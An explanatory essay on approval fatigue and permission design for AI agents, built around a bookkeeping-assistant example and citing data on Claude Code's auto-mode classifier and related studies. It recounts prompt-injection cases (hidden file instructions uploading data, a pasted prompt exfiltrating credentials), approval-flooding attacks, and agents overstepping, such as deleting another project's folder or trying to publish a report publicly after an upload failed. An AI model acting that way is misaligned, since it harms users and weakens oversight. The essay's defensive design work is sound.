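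People can also stop noticing when the contents of a familiar screen change. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which participants answered the same dialog many times in quick succession. When the text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. An owner who has approved the supplier's $1,840 many times could similarly miss a changed digit.

Other notifications can also wear down attention to confirmation requests. *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance and colleagues, shows in three experiments that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell them apart. It cites an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received nearly 26 notifications a day. If the approval app's requests look like ordinary notifications, such as parcel updates, the owner may already be habituated to them on the first day.

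### Errors that hardly ever occur

The second difficulty is that wrong payments are rare, and a changing screen wouldn't fix that. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied the effect of rarity in tasks like looking for knives in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their main result, which is that people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, compared with 7% when half did.

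Misses can be even more common when a particular target almost never appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The bookkeeping example assumes that 0.1% of payments are wrong, and any particular kind of error, such as a changed account number, would be rarer still.

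*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People needed much more evidence before reporting a target (a shift in their criterion), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (their sensitivity) showed no reliable change.

A hypothetical example shows why a reviewer might drift in that direction. She checks 1,000 payments, ten of which are wrong. With a low threshold for suspicion, she misses 7% of the wrong payments and refuses 7% of the good ones. If she raises her threshold until she misses 30% of the wrong payments, and her sensitivity stays the same, she refuses only about 0.8% of the good ones under the standard model of such decisions.

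| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments approved, out of 10 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Good payments refused, out of 990 | 69 | 8 |
| Total mistakes | 70 | 11 |
| Cost at $5,000 and $5 per mistake | about $3,850 | about $15,040 |

When she raises her threshold, she makes far fewer mistakes, and the assistant has less reason to resubmit the same payment. If she judges herself by how often she is right, she has improved. But the firm loses nearly four times as much, because the mistakes she now makes more often are much more expensive than the ones she avoids.

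In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliably smaller shift than novices. Telling people after every decision whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The owner gets similar feedback whenever a payment she approved turns out to be fine.

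These results may not carry over fully to confirmations, because searching a picture differs from judging a few lines of text. Most of the studies used targets in 2% to 5% of images, so there is little evidence about rates as low as one in 1,000. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, which may mean that researchers left some weak results unpublished. The opposite effect can occur when people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rare, they start to include borderline cases in it. An owner who rarely saw suspicious payments, and never learned which ones were wrong, might therefore start to refuse harmless ones.

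There is also some disagreement about the cause. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses to attention drifting from the task. Kirwan and colleagues' scans fit this explanation, because brain activity linked to mind wandering rose as the images repeated. If mind wandering is the main cause, the owner needs shorter sessions, but if the main cause is her expectations, she needs some reason to believe that the next payment might be wrong.

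### When skipping the details makes sense

Not reading the requests can also be sensible. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the owner spends 20 seconds checking each, she spends about five and a half hours for every wrong payment. If she catches only half of the wrong ones, each catch takes about 11 hours, or $667 at $60 an hour. Reading is worth her time if a wrong payment costs $5,000, but not if it costs $50. If the harness asks about both kinds of payment in the same way, she learns that reading is usually a waste of time.

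Browser warnings may have taught people to ignore repeated requests. According to Kirwan and colleagues, Akhawe and Felt found that people were least likely to heed the most common warning about a site's encrypted connection, and took this as a sign of warning fatigue. But the most common warning may also have been the one that was most often a false alarm, which would make ignoring it reasonable. We can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

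The best-known figure on agent confirmations has the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from the company's coding agent. Anthropic considers this a sign that many users click through by reflex, but adds that most of the commands are probably safe.

Users could approve 97% of commands while paying perfect attention. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate, so the share of refusals has fallen from 7% to 3%. That could mean users have become less careful or newer models propose fewer bad commands.

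Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so the same users don't approve everything. Plans come up less often, affect more of the work, and are something users have opinions about. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, so the gap doesn't show how many bad commands people miss. Measuring that requires showing people commands that are known to be bad.

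### Being in a hurry

Little evidence supports time pressure, the most intuitive explanation for careless approvals. Caruso and colleagues compared experiments with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits below 6 seconds, and found no significant difference in the criterion shift. They note that tasks with strict deadlines also tend to be easier in other ways, which could hide an effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce misses. Forcing slower responses did not increase detection, and neither did having two people search together.

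These experiments limited the time for the search itself. The owner, by contrast, is in a hurry because a customer is waiting or she is on her way to a meeting, and the confirmation interrupts what she wants to do. Laboratory deadlines may not reproduce that pressure. Still, a countdown before the "approve" button becomes active may not make her read the request, since she can spend those seconds thinking about the meeting.

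### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic ran the most direct test of approvals so far. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused its commands as usual. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

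The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that judges commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
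|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A total of 110 commands got past both the testers and the classifier. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers mostly noticed commands that the classifier also blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline fits both habituation and the low expectation of a rare event. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part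 of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures. They may have arrived used to such prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared much what happened in somebody else's test environment.

That last possibility is the main reason to be careful with the 13.6%. The testers had no project of their own to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. It isn't entirely clear who they were. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them developers. A dangerous shell command is also harder to recognise than a payment to an unknown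 account. Random error matters much less, since it is about two percentage points either way with 1,053 people.

Anthropic also sells the classifier and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers scoring low. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approvals, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The finding on human review also needs independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

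Volunteers shown a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the testers' rate. But the volunteers only had to judge actions, whereas the testers, like the owner, had other work to do and no reason to expect a bad command.

Anthropic also reports data from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

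### What a low catch rate does to the calculation

The earlier decision about a $5,000 payment assumed that the owner would catch half of the wrong ones. With the testers' rate and everything else unchanged, the question no longer pays:

```
saved by asking: 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000    = $0.68
cost of asking:  $0.33 + 0.999 × 0.1 × $5  ≈ $0.83
```

The loss at which asking breaks even rises from about $1,670 to about $6,100. At a catch rate of 17%, the testers' rate early in a session, asking about a possible $5,000 loss saves $0.85 on average, barely enough to cover the cost of asking. At 5%, it saves $0.25, and the break-even loss is about $16,700.

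But an owner who has stopped reading also spends less time on each question and refuses fewer good payments, so asking her can still be worthwhile. Suppose she answers in three seconds and refuses 3% of good payments, which is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Each question then costs about $0.20, so asking is still worth it at a catch rate of 13.6% and barely worth it at 5%.

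This doesn't justify settling for careless answers. An owner who read properly would save the firm $2.50 per question instead of $0.68. A bank or an insurer may also treat her approval as proof that she checked. If she didn't, the firm has taken on responsibility for the payment for little protection in return.

The formula also treats each question separately, although an unnecessary question can make the owner less attentive to the next one. Suppose that 50 trivial questions a week lower her catch rate from 17% to 5% on ten payments of $5,000 each:

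```
protection lost: 10 × 0.001 × (0.17 − 0.05) × $5,000 = $6.00 a week
per trivial question: $6.00 / 50                     = $0.12
```

Asking about a single text reminder saved the firm half a cent at best. If the earlier prompts caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment, and if the same effect applies to the owner, asking costs $0.12 in weakened attention, on top of her time. The true figure could be much smaller and still exceed the half-cent saving.

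### Users who stop the questions

Tired users read less, and many also change their settings so that they get fewer requests. Those changes stay in place after the busy period that prompted them.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a permission prompt. Few of these rules were narrow. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same thing. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

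Not everyone who turns off permission checks is careless, since some may work in a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious to maintain. Anthropic calls running without checks unsafe in most situations. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the classifier because engineers tired of permission requests were bypassing the checks entirely.

For the bookkeeping firm, the most damaging consequence of asking too often may be that the owner presses "always allow" for payments to get some peace. An inattentive owner still catches an occasional wrong payment, but after pressing "always allow" she catches none, because she no longer sees any requests, including the one for $12,000 that she would have read carefully.

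### When someone exploits the volume

Repeated requests can wear down a user's attention without anyone intending it, but an attacker can benefit from the effect. Login systems that ask users to approve each sign-in on their phones already have this problem. Kodathala and colleagues note that when an attacker can trigger these requests at will, a worn-down user eventually approves a sign-in they didn't start.

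An agent's requests are harder to recognise as an attack than unexpected sign-in requests. A sign-in request at midnight, when the user isn't signing in to anything, is a clear warning. But the bookkeeping assistant is supposed to send payment requests, so an unusual number of them may look like a day with many invoices. An agent that keeps proposing variations of a payment could also wear down the user's attention without any attacker.

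Repetition works because each request is another chance for a mistake. If the owner wrongly approves a share *m* of bad requests and her decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* bad requests gets through is:

```
chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − m)^n
```

If each request has a 20% chance of succeeding (*m* = 20%), the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% after three requests and 89% after ten. This formula assumes that the owner's decisions are independent, which real decisions aren't. A string of strange requests might alarm the owner, which would help her, or exhaust her, which would make the true chance higher than the formula suggests.

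Kodathala and colleagues tested flooding against their simulated approver who reads only the prominent fields. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded. They then had the gateway allow each session only one waiting request and six calls per minute, merge identical retries, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The range is imprecise because each result rests on only 20 trials, and a simulation can't predict how the owner would react. Still, the test shows that sensible limits leave a substantial risk if the approver is unreliable.

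Many products lack even these limits. Kodathala and colleagues could measure resistance to flooding in seven of the agent runtimes they audited, and none limited the number of approval requests within a run.

The firm should limit requests, because doing so is easy and most honest work needs few of them. But limits reduce only *n*, the number of requests. With three requests allowed, lowering *m*, the chance that the user wrongly approves each one, from 20% to 10% would cut the chance of at least one wrong approval from 49% to 27%. At the testers' catch rate, *m* is 86%, and three requests would almost certainly lead to a wrong approval.

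## Asking less often without losing the check

If the owner catches fewer errors as requests pile up, the firm can help her stay attentive by sending fewer requests. Most are for actions she would approve anyway. But every method of cutting requests also cuts some that she would have refused, so it matters which requests the firm cuts as well as how many.

### Keeping the agent in a sandbox

A sandbox removes the need to ask about an action by limiting what the action can damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which has two boundaries. The operating system prevents the agent from changing files outside its working folder, and a separate program lets it connect only to approved servers. Both are necessary. Without the network boundary, a hijacked agent could send out the files it can read, and without the file boundary, it could break out of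 the sandbox and reach the network.

The software asks the user only when the agent tries to cross a boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure does not measure mistakes, and it comes from a software company, where agents do much of their work on files in one folder.

The bookkeeping assistant could draft reminders or match receipts to copies of invoices in a sandbox, but its payments and messages have to leave the sandbox.

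Data can also leak through an approved connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outside researchers reported in Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own server, which Cowork needs to reach.

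Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, including uploads to strangers' accounts. It now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credential. The owner's allowlist has the same weakness.

### How auto mode screens actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to make decisions that would otherwise go to the user. It began as an optional preview for teams, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. It sorts actions into three groups:

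1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run at once, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run any program, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

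The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. This saves computing time, because most actions pass the first stage.

Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because injected instructions usually arrive there. But without them, the classifier can't tell where the agent found a value. If the bookkeeping assistant sent a payment to an account number from an email, such a classifier couldn't check whether the email was from the supplier.

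*Shall We Approve?* (2026), by contrast, describes a language model that judges a command by its observed effects and also receives the earlier conversation and shortened tool results. Its instructions are to treat all of this as evidence and never as orders. The conversation and tool results give the model more information but also expose it to injected text. The design suits commands whose results the software can discard, so it does not suit bank transfers.

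When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. After a mistaken block, the agent can therefore usually try again without interrupting the user.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

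| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 95% of the mistaken blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The bookkeeping firm would have the same problem with "send the auditor the March figures".

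Even a 0.4% false-block rate produces many mistaken blocks when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful:

```
harmful calls stopped:  10 × 83%      ≈ 8
harmless calls blocked: 9,990 × 0.4%  ≈ 40
```

About five in six blocked calls would then be harmless. If the owner were asked about each one, she would soon learn that the classifier's warnings are usually wrong. This is a good reason to let the agent try an alternative before asking her, at least when the alternative can't do much harm.

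Later tests gave better results, but they used different actions, so they don't show how much the 17% has improved. In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had studied.

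Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model it tested. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for classifiers. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when that model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since changed its review mode.

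Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in *Options, Not Clicks* by replaying 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 of these calls went beyond what the user had previously authorised. Auto mode blocked six of the 291, or 2.1%. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

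Li and colleagues don't consider the 2.1% a defect, because Anthropic built auto mode to stop actions that are risky in themselves, not to track what a user has approved so far. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, and the researchers took the definition of a crossing from their own competing system. Still, sending a customer's complaint to the auditor would be the same kind of error.

The distinction became more important as auto mode spread. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. On 22 October, the company said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published safety data covers only Claude Code, so it provides little evidence of how well the check works on office correspondence and payments.

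### Approving a whole plan

One approval of a plan can replace many separate questions. Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which may mean that they examine plans more closely than individual approval prompts.

Approving a plan means approving actions before the agent has worked out the details. If the owner approves "send the auditor the March totals" on Monday, before the file exists, she can't see that it will contain raw invoice rows. An email the agent reads on Tuesday may also change what it does under that approval.

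The harness can limit this by storing the plan as a list of calls and recording which details are still open:

```
pay_invoice  payee=supplier  account=0044817  invoice=2231  amount_usd=1840.00
send_file    to=auditor      file=(not made yet)
send_text    to=(15 named customers)          text=(standard reminder)
```

The payment and the 15 reminders can run as approved. The harness asks again before sending the file because the owner hasn't seen its contents. It treats any call missing from the list as a new proposal. She answers two questions instead of 17. As with a single confirmation, the harness has to build the list from the calls themselves.

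Some people supervise by watching the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This can work for an hour of programming if the user notices the agent going wrong, but it works poorly for a payment, which may be complete before anyone can interrupt it.

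### What a standing grant has to fix

The "always allow" button in many products is a standing grant with hardly any limits. In Li and colleagues' study, 13 of 16 participants said they used it just to dismiss prompts. Repeated approvals aren't a reliable sign of trust either. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A harness therefore shouldn't conclude from ten approvals in a row that the owner wants to stop being asked.

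Kodathala and colleagues' gateway builds each grant from a call the user has just approved. Every detail stays fixed except the amount, which gets a cap, and free text, which gets a maximum length. The recipient, account number, file location and web address can never vary. The grant also limits the number of uses and the total amount, and it expires. For the bookkeeping firm, a grant might look like this:

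```
tool:     pay_invoice
payee:    supplier, account 0044817 only
amount:   at most $2,000 per payment
uses:     at most 4
total:    at most $5,000
expires:  31 March
```

Under this grant, the assistant can pay no more than $5,000 in total, and only to the supplier's usual account. The limit would be $8,000 without the cap on the total, and a thief could collect the money if the account number weren't fixed.

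In the simulations described earlier, the option to create a grant protected the approver who read the prominent fields but made the careless one easier to exploit, because approving a grant also approves its later uses. Each result comes from 20 trials with assumed error rates, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The results suggest keeping the grant option away from the "approve" button. An owner who has to open a separate page and type the limits herself is less likely to create a grant by reflex.

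Kodathala and colleagues' grants last for one session, which is too short to cover monthly invoices. A longer grant reduces how often the agent must ask, but it also gives a hijacked agent more time to use the grant. The firm can compensate by lowering the grant's total limit and checking that the supplier's invoice is open and unpaid.

### Choices between "once" and "always"

Many products let users approve a single call or the tool for good, with nothing in between. Li and colleagues' program, ConLeash, offers intermediate choices. If the assistant wants to send the auditor a file from the audit folder, the owner might see:

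```
( Send this file to the auditor )
( Send any file in /audit/2026/ to the auditor )
( Refuse )
```

If she chooses the second option, a later request to send the auditor something from the payroll folder produces a new question.

ConLeash applies an earlier approval to a new call only if four properties of the call all fall within the approved limits: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. The sensitivity label follows data from one file to the next, so a compressed copy of a sensitive file is still labeled sensitive. Users can also state rules in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside this folder to strangers", and no later approval overrides them.

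Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 constructed sequences of tool calls. It made the right decision on 98.2% of 3,538 steps, running 98.3% of harmless calls without asking the user and catching 99.4% of calls that went too far. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating their own consent process, which favours their system. On the 50 real sessions, ConLeash caught 95.5% of the calls that went too far, again by the researchers' definition.

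A study of 16 people also compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited one in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Existing approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls, so those ran without a new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

This is promising, but the study measured which options people chose, not how many harmful requests they caught. A tired user could choose the broadest option each time, just as tired users now press "always allow". Unlike "always allow", though, even a broad option in ConLeash has a boundary, and crossing it prompts another question.

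ConLeash also depends on a language model to translate each call into the four properties. The translation takes 4.69 seconds and the comparison itself about 8 milliseconds, though reusing saved results could avoid most of the delay. ConLeash can't express time limits such as "allow for today", and it failed on three of the 48 rules that participants wrote, including "don't touch my photos". In the auditor's case, the label on the raw invoice rows would probably also pass to a legitimate file of totals, so the owner would get the same question about both files.

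### Batches, limits on requests and numbers to type

Batching collects requests that can wait and shows them together. Suppose the assistant proposes ten payments during the day, and the owner would take 20 seconds to answer each one separately. At four o'clock, the harness shows her all ten in one list. Nine match earlier payments, and the tenth, which is unusually large, appears at the top. If she spends five seconds on each routine payment and 30 on the large one, she needs 75 seconds instead of 200 and is interrupted once instead of ten times.

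One careless tap can approve all ten payments, and a bad payment is easy to hide in a long list. The owner should be able to refuse a single payment without rejecting the rest. Payments to new accounts should stay out of the batch, so she sees each on its own screen. The longer wait also makes the harness's last check before payment more important.

Limits on pending confirmation requests have to apply across sessions as well as within each one. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allows each user three pending requests in total, so a hijacked agent can't get around the limit by opening many sessions.

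Number matching makes it harder to approve a request by reflex. Some login systems show a number on the screen where someone is signing in, and the user must type it into their phone. If a stranger starts the sign-in, the user has no number to type.

This protection is weaker for an agent, because the owner did start the task and the number would be on her screen whether or not the payment was right. Typing it would show that she had looked at the device, not that she had checked the payee. It makes more sense to have her type something that depends on the action, such as the amount on the paper invoice. That takes longer, so the firm should reserve it for a few important payments.

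### A simulation of how much to ask

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated what happens when a policy sends more or fewer questions to an approver who tires. In sessions of ten tasks, each question made the simulated approver more likely to say yes to the next one.

| What the gateway asked about | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 35% |
| Amounts and new payees only | 31% |
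| Nothing | 62% |

When the gateway asked only about amounts and new payees, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking, and six came from questions the approver got wrong. When it asked about everything, nearly all of the 35 points presumably came from wrong approvals. The narrower policy therefore made the approver much more reliable but lost most of that benefit by letting harmful actions through unchecked.

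This suggests that further safeguards would help most against attacks that don't trigger a confirmation request. If a classifier or a fixed rule stopped half of them, the total would fall from 31% to about 19%. But the ranking of the policies depends on the researchers' assumption about how quickly the approver tires, so the four-point difference between asking about everything and asking selectively is too small to rely on.

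Asking selectively need not mean asking often. On 97 harmless tasks from the same benchmark, the gateway asked 0.75 questions per task on average, and every task was completed. But those tasks are much shorter than a week of bookkeeping.

### Should a classifier replace the person?

For routine commands, the evidence favours the classifier. It isn't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment testers caught very few commands that it missed. Without it, there may be no check at all, since many users turn off permission prompts. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure comes from the company and measures convenience, but convenience affects whether people leave a safeguard on.

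Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because a classifier built on a language model can be manipulated in the same way as the agent it guards. The classifier also has to infer what the user wants, whereas a user who approves an action or writes a rule states it directly. They also point out that no product in their survey relied on a language model alone. That argument has weakened since April 2026 because Anthropic has made a classifier the default, though fixed rules supplement it and the system returns to human approval after repeated blocks.

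Classifiers and people can both miss a harmful action that the user has unknowingly requested. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like ordinary instructions but also told Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would detect nothing unusual, since the request came from the user, and the employee might well have approved the action too. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on what the agent can read and where it can send data would reliably have prevented the theft.

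Asking a person is most useful when they know something the classifier doesn't. The owner knows whether she ordered office furniture or promised a customer more time to pay. Several of the auto mode users Vorwerck interviewed make exceptions for such cases. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. Their exceptions are stronger evidence because Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode.

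A classifier should replace the owner's routine clicks, but she should still make the decisions about payments and messages that depend on what she knows. The classifier can safely add a question or block a call that the rules would allow. It shouldn't be able to cancel a question that the rules require, because an attacker who fooled it would then also remove the owner's check.

### A policy for the bookkeeping assistant

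The firm can now combine these methods with its earlier triggers. Suppose the assistant proposes 275 actions in a typical week:

| Proposed action | Per week | What the harness does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, rename or draft in the sandbox | 200 | Run | 0 |
| Send one listed customer a standard reminder | 60 | Run if the bill is still unpaid | 0 |
| Pay the supplier for an order the owner entered | 6 | Run under a standing grant if the amounts match | 0 |
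| Make any other payment to the supplier | 2 | Ask in the daily batch | 2 |
| Pay someone new | 2 | Ask separately | 2 |
| Send the auditor a file of totals | 3 | Run if the file's history shows only totals | 0 |
| Send the auditor payroll or customer data | 1 | Ask, and show where the data came from | 1 |
| Text more than 20 customers | 1 | Ask once, with the full text and a spending ceiling | 1 |

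The owner answers six questions a week instead of 275. At 20 seconds each, all 275 would take her about an hour and a half. If she spends 30 seconds on each of the six, she needs three minutes.

Four of the six questions are about recipients on her allowlist. An $18,400 payment to the supplier doesn't match the $1,840 order, so the grant doesn't cover it and the harness prompts her to confirm it. If the record of a file's origins is incomplete, the harness also prompts her about the file, which may add a question in some weeks.

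The supplier grant is safer because the amount comes from the owner's own order rather than from an email. The assistant must not be able to edit those orders, or it could create a match for any invoice. A change to the supplier's account number cancels the grant, and no more payments go out until the owner confirms the new number by phone.

Under this policy, the firm accepts some small losses. At the error rate and cost assumed earlier, mistakes in the 60 reminders cost the firm an average of $0.60 a week, while asking the owner to confirm those reminders would take $20 of the owner's time.

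A classifier checks the 69 messages, files and payments that run outside the sandbox each week without the owner being asked. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, it would make this mistake about once every four weeks. The harness should send blocked actions to the owner instead of letting the assistant look for another route, because an agent's alternative can be worse than its first attempt. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website, and auto mode stopped it.

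The firm can also test whether the owner is still reading the requests. Once a month, the harness could show her a fake request with a changed account number, without moving any money, and tell her right afterwards whether she caught it. Twelve tests a year give only a rough estimate of her catch rate, but they give her reason to expect that the next request might be wrong. If she approves two fakes in a row, the firm should look for questions to remove, and she should make the largest payments herself until she catches fakes again.
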